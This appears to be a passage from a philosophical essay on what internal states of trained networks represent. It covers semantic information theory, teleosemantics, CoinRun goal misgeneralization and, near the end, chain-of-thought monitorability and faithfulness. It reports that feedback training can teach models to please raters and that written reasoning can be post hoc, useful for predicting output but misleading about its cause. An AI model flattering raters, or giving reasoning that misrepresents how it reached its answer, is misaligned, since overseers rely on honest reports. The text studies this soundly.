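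The definition of content doesn't allow for error on a particular occasion, for the same reason that Skyrms's list of probability changes doesn't. A state's content is a list of probabilities for the environment, and coarse-graining never gives zero probability to a situation in which the state occurs.

Sometimes several different interventions are optimal. For example, a system might have information about several equally good food sources but have time to reach only one. Keeping the information about any one of them may then be enough, and each choice gives the system's states a different content. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as redundancy. That is reasonable for measuring the amount of information, but having several optimal interventions means that the procedure does not always determine what a state is about.

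### A forager with a noisy sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager that crosses a flat surface at constant speed and dies when its fuel runs out. When food comes within a distance R, the forager heads straight for it. It collects any food within a shorter distance r. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

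They scrambled the information by adding a random error to the direction in which the forager turns. The error can be up to a fraction η of a half-turn to either side, and each detection then provides log₂(1/η) bits of information. For example, if η is 1/8, each detection provides 3 bits.

A forager whose direction is wrong by an angle θ passes food at the edge of its range at a distance of R sin θ, and still collects it if that distance is no more than r. The critical level of noise is therefore given by

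sin(πη) = r/R

In the simulations, R was four times r, so the forager could be wrong by up to 14.5 degrees without missing its target. That margin corresponds to about 3.6 bits of information. The forager's expected lifetime fell steeply when it had less information than this, but with more it lived almost as long as with a perfect sensor. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold, and they found the same threshold for several speeds and four search strategies.

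The threshold relaxes the original definition, which allows no loss of viability. With 6 bits, the forager still reaches every target, but its path to food at the edge of its range is about 0.1% longer on average. Any noise lengthens some journeys slightly, so under the original definition the forager would need a perfect sensor, which carries infinitely many bits about direction. Anyone who uses the method has to decide how much loss to ignore.

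The result also depends on how much food there is. As the forager approaches the speed at which it collects as much fuel as it burns without having to steer, its expected lifetime grows without limit, even with a useless sensor. The original sensor would then carry little or no semantic information.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model in which living things help regulate a planet's conditions. They also discuss proposals to test the theory on synthetic cells.

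Other researchers have changed what counts as viability. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) suggests, among other options, an agent's ability to extract usable energy from its surroundings. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence", where the goal is an effective drug. Bartlett's *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) no longer gives viability a primary role.

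### Using a network's loss or reward

For a trained network, the obvious replacement for viability is expected reward, or the loss with its sign reversed. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that much of their method works for any dynamical system, and most of the steps carry over. The system is an internal state, the environment is the input or the world behind it, and the time span is one output or one episode. Scrambling becomes a form of patching, which replaces the internal state with the one the network has on another input in the same group.

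Suppose the mouse's state carries 2 bits about the position of the cheese and 1 bit about whether the walls are black or white, which does not affect its moves. Let V be the share of trials on which the mouse reaches the cheese. Scrambling the information about the walls leaves V at 100%. Making the state the same for north and east preserves 1.5 bits about the cheese but lowers V to 75%, because the mouse has to guess between those two directions. Scrambling all the information lowers V to 25%. So 2 of the state's 3 bits are semantic information, an efficiency of 0.67.

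Searching for the best grouping is impractical in a large network. There are 52 ways to group five environment states, 115,975 ways to group ten, and far too many to try for a set of texts. A researcher can still test a few plausible groupings, and any that leaves the reward unchanged gives an upper limit on the amount of semantic information in the state. As with other interventions, the researcher has to scramble all copies of the information at the same time.

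The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced, also looks for the least information that a task requires. As *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) explains, it seeks a representation Z that keeps as little information as possible about the input X and as much as possible about the target Y. To do this, it minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much the target matters. The bottleneck constructs a new representation from the statistics of the task. The scrambling test intervenes on an existing network, so it can show which information that network relies on.

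The thermodynamic multiplier does not carry over, because reward and energy have no common unit. Reward is also no longer tied to the system's continued existence, since a simulated mouse that misses the cheese still exists afterwards, with the same connection strengths. On the original definition, a trained network stored on a computer is much like the rock, because scrambling its information about one input does not change its chances of lasting a year.

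### Whose goal is it?

The mouse example also illustrates Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection that a goal assigned from outside gives information a meaning only for whoever assigned the goal. Suppose an observer changes nothing in the mouse but now scores it on whether it leaves the middle of the floor. It always does, even with its state fully scrambled, so the state has 0 bits of semantic information. If the observer scores the same mouse on avoiding the cheese, the state has 2 bits again, but their value is negative.

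Their own theory partly shares this problem. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", but Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede in the 2018 paper that the scientist chooses the viability function. They give three reasons why this choice is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function: viability applies to every physical system, existing is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time, and it may be possible to derive viability from the system's own dynamics.

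The last reason is the most promising, but they leave that derivation to future work. The second has awkward exceptions. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so information about the intruder's location shortens the bee's life. Measured by the bee's own survival, this information has negative value, although the bee needs it to defend the hive.

Someone could also reply that a training objective is not outside the system in the way an observer's score is. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception and knowledge, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They do not offer this as a theory of content, but if they are right, the reward helps explain why a network has the states it has. Rewarding the mouse for avoiding cheese during training would have produced a different network,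 whereas changing the score afterwards leaves the network unchanged. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* argues that reward needs a complement in worlds where the current state is not enough to predict what comes next. It proposes a drive towards a coupling between agent and environment that helps to constitute both.

This reply does show that the training objective is better justified than an arbitrary score. It even allows something close to the original definition while training continues, if what has to persist is the network's wiring. Scrambling a useful state would then lower the reward, and training would change the wiring. Once training stops, however, the wiring stays the same whatever the network does. The claim that the objective still gives the network's states their meaning then depends on the network's past, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a theory that depends only on how the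 system works now.

### Two kinds of animat

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) also looks for meaning in the system as it is now, but rejects the idea that meaning lies in correlation with the world. She draws on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that includes a measure of how much the parts of a system constrain one another.

Animats are simulated creatures with small evolved brains. In this experiment, each brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden units, all either on or off. Blocks fell one at a time, and an animat had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, with selection for the number of blocks handled correctly. Thirteen reached perfect scores. Six of these had recurrent connections, which let activity feed back to earlier units, and the other seven were feedforward.

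One way to measure representation in such a brain is the conditional mutual information between the environment and the internal states, given the sensors. Conditioning on the sensors excludes information that the brain copies from them at that moment, so a simple camera would score zero. In a similar task, larger animats reached only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis objects that an investigator must choose the environmental categories in advance, and that the result does not show whether the information matters to the animat.

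She looks instead at how the state of each mechanism constrains the rest of the system. The cause information of a mechanism in state m is the difference between two distributions over the system's previous states:

D(p(previous state | m), p(previous state))

In the second distribution, every previous state is equally likely, as if a researcher had set the system to each in turn. For example, an AND gate is on only if both inputs were on, so finding the gate on narrows four possible pairs of inputs to one. Effect information applies the same idea to the system's next state. Integrated information, written Φ, is roughly the smallest amount of this kind of information that any division of the system into parts would lose. A feedforward network has a Φ of 0 because some part of it is not constrained by the rest.

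In the recurrent animat that Albantakis examines in detail, two hidden units constrain each other and have a Φ above 0. She concludes that they form an entity with its own boundary, whereas the feedforward brain is only a series of switches that an observer groups together. She thinks a goal can be meaningful to a system only if it is part of such an integrated structure. She also thinks intrinsic goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms, and she does not claim that the recurrent animat has goals.

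The experiment suggests the main objection. Both kinds of animat catch and avoid blocks perfectly, and Albantakis accepts that a large enough feedforward network could in principle solve any task. So Φ cannot explain why one animat catches small blocks and another doesn't, which is the kind of difference a claim about goals is supposed to explain. Albantakis replies that agency depends on what a system is, not on what it does. But this changes the question from whether an outcome explains the behaviour to whether there is a unified subject for whom the outcome could matter.

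Integration may still have practical advantages. In a harder task that had four block sizes and required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis argues that such brains need fewer units and connections than feedforward brains with the same function. This would explain why evolution favours integration, but it would not explain what any state is about. Two units could constrain each other in the same way whether the blocks were food, danger or signals from a faulty sensor. Her objection to correlation is also weaker against Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method than against probes, because scrambling tests whether information about the world makes a difference to the system.

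## Using the history of training to say what a state is for

A mouse that always moves a quarter turn clockwise from the cheese may have a faulty nose or faulty legs, and we need its history to tell which, because measurements on the finished mouse cannot show it. Suppose training produced a mouse that always reached the cheese, and an engineer later twisted its nose by a quarter turn. The state that used to occur when the cheese was north now occurs when the cheese is west. Training connected that state to moving north because the cheese was north when the state occurred, so the state is now false and the legs respond to it correctly. If the engineer had twisted the legs instead, the state would be true and the response wrong.

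Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use functions in this way. They hold that a state's content depends on what the state is for, or on the functions of the parts that produce or use it. Most of these theories are historical, meaning that a part is for whatever effect explains why selection or learning kept it.

### Consumers and producers

Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is a founding work of teleosemantics, explains a signal's content by starting from its consumer, which is whatever uses the signal. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) illustrates her theory with the honeybee's dance, whose function is to guide the bees that watch it to food. The bees fly where the dance directs them, and this gets them food only if food is there. The dance's content is therefore "food is there", and a dance that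 sends them to an empty field is false.

This allows for error on a single occasion, which mutual information could not do. Mann and Pain point out that the consumer's function determines which situation each signal is supposed to correspond to, and a signal can fail to correspond to that situation.

False signals can even outnumber true ones. In the earlier mimicry example, a predator's avoidance state occurred more often with harmless droneflies than with bees, which was a problem for theories on which a state is about whatever it correlates with most strongly. On Millikan's theory, the state is about bees, or about danger, because avoiding an insect benefited the predator's ancestors only when the insect could sting.

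In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that a state's content depends on the function of the system that produces it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes her example of a toad whose perceptual state fires in response to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so selection kept it. Neander takes the content to be "small, dark, moving thing", because the function of the toad's visual system is to respond to such things.

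In *Reality and Representation* (1987), David Papineau proposed that a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the desires behind the action. If the mouse wants cheese, its "north" state is true when going north gets it cheese. On this view, we need a claim about the mouse's goals before we can say what the state represents.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines several of these ideas. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly across a range of conditions, and if evolution, learning, the system's own survival or a designer has stabilised it. Shea then looks for exploitable relations between the system's internal states and the world. These can be correlations, or structural correspondences like the one between a map and a city. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system performs its task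 function.

### The soprano and the glass

Something can have a meaning and have an effect without the meaning helping to explain the effect. Fred Dretske's example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered if they had meant something else or nothing at all. Most accounts of content leave this possibility open. The mouse's "north" state might be about cheese and might cause the move north, yet its being about cheese could be irrelevant to why it causes the move.

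Dretske's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. When a room cools and a thermostat switches on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why a drop in temperature switches on the furnace and not, say, the garden lights.

Meaning can be part of a structuring cause, though not a triggering cause. Suppose a state of the mouse indicates that the cheese is north. During learning, the mouse gets cheese by going north in that state, and this strengthens the connection between the state and the move. The state now causes the move because of what it indicated. Dretske says that learning has recruited the state as a cause and so given it the function of indicating that the cheese is north. Once the state has this function, it can misrepresent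 where the cheese is.

This is the reading of claim 4 suggested at the start. Overwriting the "north" pattern tests what triggers the move, but a claim about reasons is partly about why that pattern came to trigger it.

### How gradient descent recruits a state

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. It repeatedly adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. For a simple network, we can see exactly how these adjustments depend on correlation.

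Suppose the mouse's state consists of four units, one of which comes on in each trial, and each unit has a connection to each of the four moves. The trainer counts a move as correct if it leads to the cheese. If the loss is cross-entropy, each step changes the connection from unit s to move m in proportion to

average of rₛ × (yₘ − pₘ)

Here rₛ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, yₘ is 1 if m is the correct move and 0 if it is not, and pₘ is the probability the network gives to m.

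At the start, the network gives each move a probability of 1/4. If a unit comes on exactly when the cheese is north, the quantity for its connection to the move north is 1/4 × (1 − 1/4), or about 0.19, so the connection grows. If the unit instead came on at random, the cheese would be north on only a quarter of the trials when the unit was on. The quantity would be 1/4 × (1/4 − 1/4), or 0, and the connection would not change. So the correlation between the unit and the cheese's position helps determine the wiring, as Dretske's account requires.

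The formula also helps us choose between scent and cheese. On the draughty floor, the cheese is north on 90% of the trials in which the state occurs, so the quantity is 1/4 × (0.9 − 1/4), or 0.16. The state correlates better with the scent, but the formula leaves that correlation out because the correct move depends on where the cheese is. The history of training therefore favours the cheese, although mutual information favoured the scent. A follower of Neander could still reply that the nose's function is to respond to scent.

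Training by gradient descent may not count as selection, since evolution works on a population whose members vary at random and leave different numbers of offspring, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers the lack of random variation the crucial difference, but argues that it does not matter for teleosemantics, because both processes optimise and both let us distinguish normal from abnormal performance. This seems right, because a historical theory requires that a part's effect explain why the part is there, and the formula shows how this happens without a population.

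Dretske's theory fits gradient descent better than it fits evolution, because in the network, earlier successes and failures formed the connection itself. Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), asks why all the children in a room can read at a certain level. If the school admitted only children who could, that policy explains why the room contains good readers, but not why any particular child can read. Dretske argued similarly that natural selection explains why there are animals with a certain instinct, but not why this animal's nervous system is wired as it is. In the earlier example of a trainer who kept the best of thousands of random tables, the entry "scent north: go north" was in the table before any mouse used it. The table's success explains why the trainer kept it, but not how the entry got there.

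Still, training does not give every part of a network a function. The spare units that copy the direction of the scent but connect to nothing cannot affect the loss, so gradient descent does nothing to preserve the copy. Other features are side effects of changes that were useful elsewhere. So a researcher who claims that a state has a function needs evidence about that state, beyond the fact that the network was trained.

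### From the training history to a content

These theories suggest a procedure for a trained network:

1. Find the consumer. Intervene on the state to see which later parts respond to it, and how.
2. Find the correlation that explains why this response lowered the loss during training.
3. Check the explanation by training the network again from the same starting weights, on data in which the proposed feature no longer goes together with its rivals.
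4. Read off the content, which is the condition that made the response successful. The state is wrong whenever it occurs without that condition.

For the mouse, the consumer is the part that chooses a move, and the proposed feature is the position of the cheese. To check this, the researcher could pump scent from a random side while leaving the cheese where it was. If the connection from the "north" state to the move north no longer forms, scent alone cannot explain why the original connection formed. The state's content is "cheese to the north", so the state is false on the trial where the experimenter sprays scent there. The disjunctive content "cheese or spray to the north" is ruled out because going towards sprayed scent never lowered the loss.

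The procedure also gives a sensible answer for Othello-GPT. Its later layers use the state of each square to rank the possible moves. The legality of those moves, and so the loss, depends on whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. This supports reading the state as "mine" or "yours", as Nanda and colleagues did, rather than as "black" or "white". A researcher could check this by training the same network on a variant of the game in which only disc colour determined which moves were legal.

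Retraining a large language model many times would be very expensive. A researcher can instead train smaller models on altered data, or compare saved copies of the large model from different stages of training to see when a response appeared. Both methods give weaker evidence than retraining would, because a smaller model may solve the task differently, and comparing saved copies does not separate the effects of features that always occurred together in the training data.

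### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

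The agent often picked up the coin by accident. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the 59% success rate is little evidence that it was after coins.

The training data could not have taught the agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin was always there during training. A second trainer who rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, rather than for getting the coin, would give the same reward at the same moment. If both trainers also used the same starting weights and random numbers, every update would be the same, and they would end up with identical networks.

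Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for shows how the two training histories differ. In his example, a toy contains balls of various sizes and colours that fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and all of them happen to be green. There is selection of green balls, but selection for small size, because size determines whether a ball gets through. Contact with the coin caused the original agent's reward, so there was selection of agents that run right, but selection for reaching the coin. For the second trainer's agent, there was selection for reaching the end.

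The frog that snaps at small black specks raises the same problem, because it also snaps at black pellets. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot distinguish between snapping at flies and snapping at black specks if the two always went together. Sober's distinction answers part of this objection, since flies benefited the frog's ancestors because they were nutritious, not because they were black. But theorists disagree about whether the property that caused the benefit is the content of the frog's state. For Millikan, the state is about food, so it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. For Neander, the state is about a small, dark, moving thing, so it is true of the pellet, and the frog is just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

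On Dretske's theory, training could not have recruited any state for indicating that the coin was to the right, because the coin was to the right of the agent at every moment of training and no state can indicate a condition that never varies. Likewise, no state carried information about the cheese when the cheese was always north. In the formula for gradient descent, a state has no correlation with a constant. The agent could still acquire a general tendency to run right, together with states that indicated what did vary, such as gaps and monsters. Running right was for getting the coin, but this does not give the agent a state about where the coin is.

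The distance to the coin did vary, and here it really is indeterminate what the state represents. The agent of Langosco and colleagues has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave much higher estimates near the end of a level, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. A high estimate there could mean that reward is near, which is false when the coin is elsewhere. Or the underlying state could represent the wall, in which case the state is accurate and only the estimate based on it is wrong.

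The end of the level also involved both a wall and a direction. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour followed the direction. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so it followed the wall instead. In training, the reward did not distinguish either the direction or the wall from the coin.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These results fit Dretske's account, because a state that indicates the coin's position can improve the reward once that position varies. But the results come from new agents with different training histories, so they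 do not show that the original agent had a state about the coin and failed to use it.

Some cases have no answer even when we know the reward rule. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the rule rewarded the agent for reaching the only object in the maze, neither the colour nor the shape caused the reward, so Sober's distinction favours neither. The researchers call this a misgeneralised goal only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

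One response is to accept that content is sometimes indeterminate. Hutto and Myin go further, arguing that functions cannot fix content at all, because selection does not distinguish between different descriptions of the same thing. Mann and Pain reply that a state can be true or false without presenting its object under a particular description, and that Millikan's theory only has to explain how it can be true or false. This is a good reply when the descriptions pick out the same condition, as "coin" and "the yellow disc that gives the reward" do in the game, but it does not help with "coin" and "end of the level", which are true in different situations.

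### Identical networks with different pasts

The two CoinRun trainers are a realistic version of a famous objection to historical theories. As Landau and Keren recount, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves like the original but has no past, so on a historical theory its states have no content. The counterpart for a network would be a random number generator that happened to output the weights of a trained one. An ordinary copy of a network is different because its weights result from the original's training.

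Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. This is plausible for a duplicate person, but a duplicate network with fixed weights never learns, so it would never acquire content this way, even if it answered every question as well as the original.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who want a theory based only on how a system works now, object to this dependence on the past. Someone might agree with them because, if the two CoinRun agents are identical, we can predict where each will run without knowing which trainer produced it. If a theory implies that one critic's estimate is false and the other's is true, that distinction seems to make no practical difference.

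The reply is that predicting an output and explaining why the network is wired to produce it are different tasks. Both agents run right because of the same present cause, but explaining why each was built to do so requires mentioning the coin for only one of them. History also supplies a standard of correctness that present dynamics may lack, as it did for the clockwise mouse. Calling a state false requires such a standard, even though forecasting the output does not.

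Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to ground functions and norms in how an organism currently maintains itself. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on its doing so, and the heart in turn depends on them. A duplicate heart in a duplicate body would therefore have the same function as the original. They extend the idea to habits, since acting on a habit strengthens the structures behind it, as water deepens the riverbed that channels it. They add that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that only a web of habits that depend on one another can support norms for behaviour.

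Like viability, this account is hard to apply to a finished network, because the network's parts do not maintain one another by working well. A network still in training is a closer match, because successful responses become stronger, but they are strengthened by a trainer's loss rather than by the network's own upkeep. The account therefore avoids the problem of the duplicate but gives most present networks no functions.

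Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different objection. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that teleosemantics applies only to states that downstream parts of the system already use in an organised way to guide behaviour. Teleosemantics can therefore explain what a representation is about, but not how a system first came to have representations, because it assumes the organisation that needs explaining. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's account, since a system needs a suitable architecture before it can learn to respond to an indicator.

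Gradient descent offers a partial reply, because we can watch organised use of the state develop from a random start. At first, the mouse's state affects its moves in an arbitrary way that doesn't suit the position of the cheese. The correlation then shapes the connections until the response is suitable. This process requires a causal connection that training can adjust, but the later part of the network need not already be using the state as a representation.

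Wu could answer that this only produces a statistical encoding, a state tuned to regularities in the training data. For Wu, a state is a representation only if later operations are sensitive to what it is about, and if a failure counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just for an observer. The mouse with fixed wiring does not meet the second condition, since nothing in it registers that it has missed the cheese. So the reply works for the modest notion of content in claim 3, but not for a richer notion that includes recognising one's own errors. Anyone who uses the procedure should say which notion they mean.

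### What pretraining could make a language model's states about

A language model learns mostly from text, which raises the question of how its states could be about anything outside text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give this question its current form in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where they distinguish five senses in which a representation might be grounded. It could refer to things in the world, be linked to perception and movement, stand in relations to other representations, depend on shared communication, or connect to a store of knowledge. They argue that reference is the fundamental one, because the other four link representations to further representations. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) addresses the same problem of how a model that computes over vectors could have outputs about entities or events.

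Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that reference depends on two relations together. The state must carry information about the thing, and selection or learning must have given it the function of doing so. Adding cameras and limbs to a system would therefore not settle whether its states refer. They imagine brain implants that record everything that millions of people perceive and do over their lifetimes. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link words, sights and movements very richly, but, like a language model, it would learn only from data that people had produced through their own dealings with the world.

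Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, rewards a language model for predicting the next word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that the model's states could still have the function of tracking the world, not only words, because tracking the world could help it predict. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Training would then select for states that track features of the world.

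The reply is sound but incomplete, because the loss depends on what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Many texts say Napoleon was unusually short, though he was not. A state that makes "short" more likely after his name still lowers the loss, so its function seems to be to track what people write about him. Where people mostly write the truth, the loss alone cannot show whether a state's function is to track the fact or what people write about it, and the model is in the same position as the CoinRun agent.

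The case that a state has content about the world is stronger when the state helps with many kinds of prediction. Suppose a state distinguishes cities in the southern hemisphere, and later layers use it to predict that summer in Sydney starts in December, that the midday sun is in the north and that certain stars are visible. These predictions have few words in common, and the city's location explains why the same state helps with all of them. An account based on word patterns would need a separate explanation for each. A researcher could test this by training small models on texts about an invented planet with the seasons reversed, and checking whether the state's uses change together.

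### What later training and the prompt could add

Companies usually train a model further after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers provide the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models with this training are especially good candidates for having states that refer to the world. The training could help because, if raters check the answers and mark down false ones, the truth of an answer helps explain its reward. Training can then lead the model to use a state because that state indicates whether a claim is true.

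But raters reward what they believe and what they like. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives as one initial reason for doubt that such training teaches models to tell people what they want to hear. If raters approved of exactly the true answers, training rewarded "true" and "likely to please the rater" equally, as with the coin and the end of the level. To separate them, a researcher would need training examples in which the raters were wrong and some other source, such as a measurement or a program's test results, determined the reward. The state's function may also change between stages of training. A state that pretraining kept because it helped predict common claims could later serve to filter out false ones, while its activity on most sentences stays the same.

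In-context learning, in which a model picks up a new word or task from a few examples in its prompt, is a harder case because it changes none of the model's weights. No feedback has strengthened the response to the new word, so on a strict reading of Dretske nothing has been recruited. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless count in-context learning among the developments that help current models meet the conditions for grounding.

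On Millikan's theory, a new state can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing matches. Similarly, a prompt might say that "blick" means cheese lying to the north. If training kept a mechanism because it linked new words to the definitions given for them, then the state it forms for "blick" has a derived function. Its content is "cheese to the north", and a copying error that linked the word to the south would be a misrepresentation. Evidence for such a claim has to concern the general mechanism. It has to show whether training included many passages that define a term and then use it, and whether the mechanism handles other invented words the same way.

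## Testing whether a stated reason produced the output

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often includes a reason for the answer, but a reason can come before an answer without producing it. The text alone therefore doesn't establish claim 4, that the system produced the output because of a certain content.

The same is true of people. Suppose Ana takes the bus because her friend is on it. The bus is also the cheapest way to travel and Ana likes to save money, but today she would have paid more to sit with her friend. The low fare is a reason to take the bus, but it isn't why she takes it. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. As Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson took a reason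 to have two parts: an attitude in favour of some kind of action, such as wanting to save money, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He held that a person acts for that reason only if the two together cause the action. His main argument was that nothing else seems to explain the "because" in a sentence like "Ana took the bus because her friend was on it".

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that causation alone does not explain why Ana acted on one reason and not the other. We also have to say that one was stronger, and philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. The objection may weaken Davidson's argument, but to find out which of two reasons is stronger in a network, researchers would still have to intervene by removing one and seeing whether the output changes.

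### Two systems that give the same reasons

Suppose a prompt says that the train is faster and the bus is cheaper, and asks which to take. System A tosses a coin to choose between two rationales, "speed matters most" and "price matters most", and works out its answer from the rationale. System B tosses a coin to choose the answer and states it. It then writes whichever rationale fits, and its output copies the answer it already stated.

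Both systems output "train" half the time, always with the rationale about speed, and "bus" the other half, always with the rationale about price. Knowing the rationale reduces the uncertainty about the output from 1 bit to 0, so I(output; rationale | prompt) is 1 bit for both systems.

To distinguish the systems, a researcher can take a run where the rationale is "speed matters most", change it to "price matters most", and leave system B's announcement of "train" in place. System A then outputs "bus", while system B still outputs "train". If the researcher also changed the announcement, both outputs would change and the researcher would learn nothing about the rationale.

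Language models could easily work like system B. Randomness normally affects a language model only when it samples a word, so an early phrase such as "probably the train" might settle the answer, and the reasons that follow might only fit what the model has already written.

A third system always gives the rationale "price matters most" and the answer "bus". Neither varies, so the mutual information between them is 0 bits. But the system may compute the answer from the rationale, in which case changing "price" to "speed" would change the answer to "train". The same problem arises when researchers set a language model to choose the most likely word at every step, as they often do. Each prompt then gives one rationale and one answer, so the mutual information for that prompt is 0 whether or not the answer depends on the rationale.

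### What positive mutual information guarantees

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove what this quantity does establish. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. Let Y be an attribute of the output, such as whether it recommends the cheaper option, that depends only on the output and the prompt. Then

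I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first term on the right is the information the reasoning provides about the attribute, and the second is the information it provides about the rest of the output. Neither term can be negative.

Now let δ be the improvement in accuracy when the best possible guesser of Y sees the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues show that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

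The reasoning Z can help someone guess an attribute Y of the output O only if I(O;Z|X), the mutual information between reasoning and output given X, is positive. If it is 0, then I(Y;Z|X) is 0 too.

A rationale can carry information about the output even when δ is 0. Suppose system A ends each answer with a full stop or an exclamation mark at random. The rationale still carries 1 bit about the output, but it doesn't help anyone guess the punctuation. δ can also be 0 when the rationale carries some information about the attribute being guessed. If the rationale only moves the probability of the attribute between 0.8 and 0.9, the best guess is "yes" either way.

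Anwar and colleagues also note that a rationale written after the fact, or one that contains excerpts of the output, can satisfy the necessary condition. System B's rationale, for example, raises the accuracy of guesses about whether it will recommend the cheaper option from 50% to 100%, although the rationale has no effect on the recommendation. The rationale is therefore useful for predicting the output but misleading about the reason for it.

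### Cutting the reasoning short and editing it

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They warned that reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily cause it.

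In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. One problem required the model to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model's reasoning reached 6%, and it chose 4.67% from the listed answers instead of 7.2%. Ranked by how often the answer changed, the sets of questions were in nearly the same order as in the first test.

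They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. The dots did not improve accuracy. Reasoning could also influence answers without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet it changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra.

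Recent studies find that difficulty largely explains these differences. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that models still answer easy questions correctly after their reasoning is corrupted, but follow the reasoning on hard questions even when it is wrong. Across 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. Difficulty here is relative to the model. Further training on reasoning partly offset the pattern in one model. Probes could detect from a model's internal states how much it would rely on its reasoning in a given case, but adding the probes' directions to those states did not reliably change that reliance. The probe results therefore supported claim 1 but not claim 2.

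*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways to find a model's answer partway through its reasoning: probing its internal states, forcing it to answer at once, and having a monitor read the text so far. On easier questions, the first two were accurate from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved gradually. The reasoning on easy questions thus resembles system B's rationale, except that the prompt, rather than a coin, settles the answer. Later text could still overturn an answer that a probe finds early, so a researcher should edit that text too.

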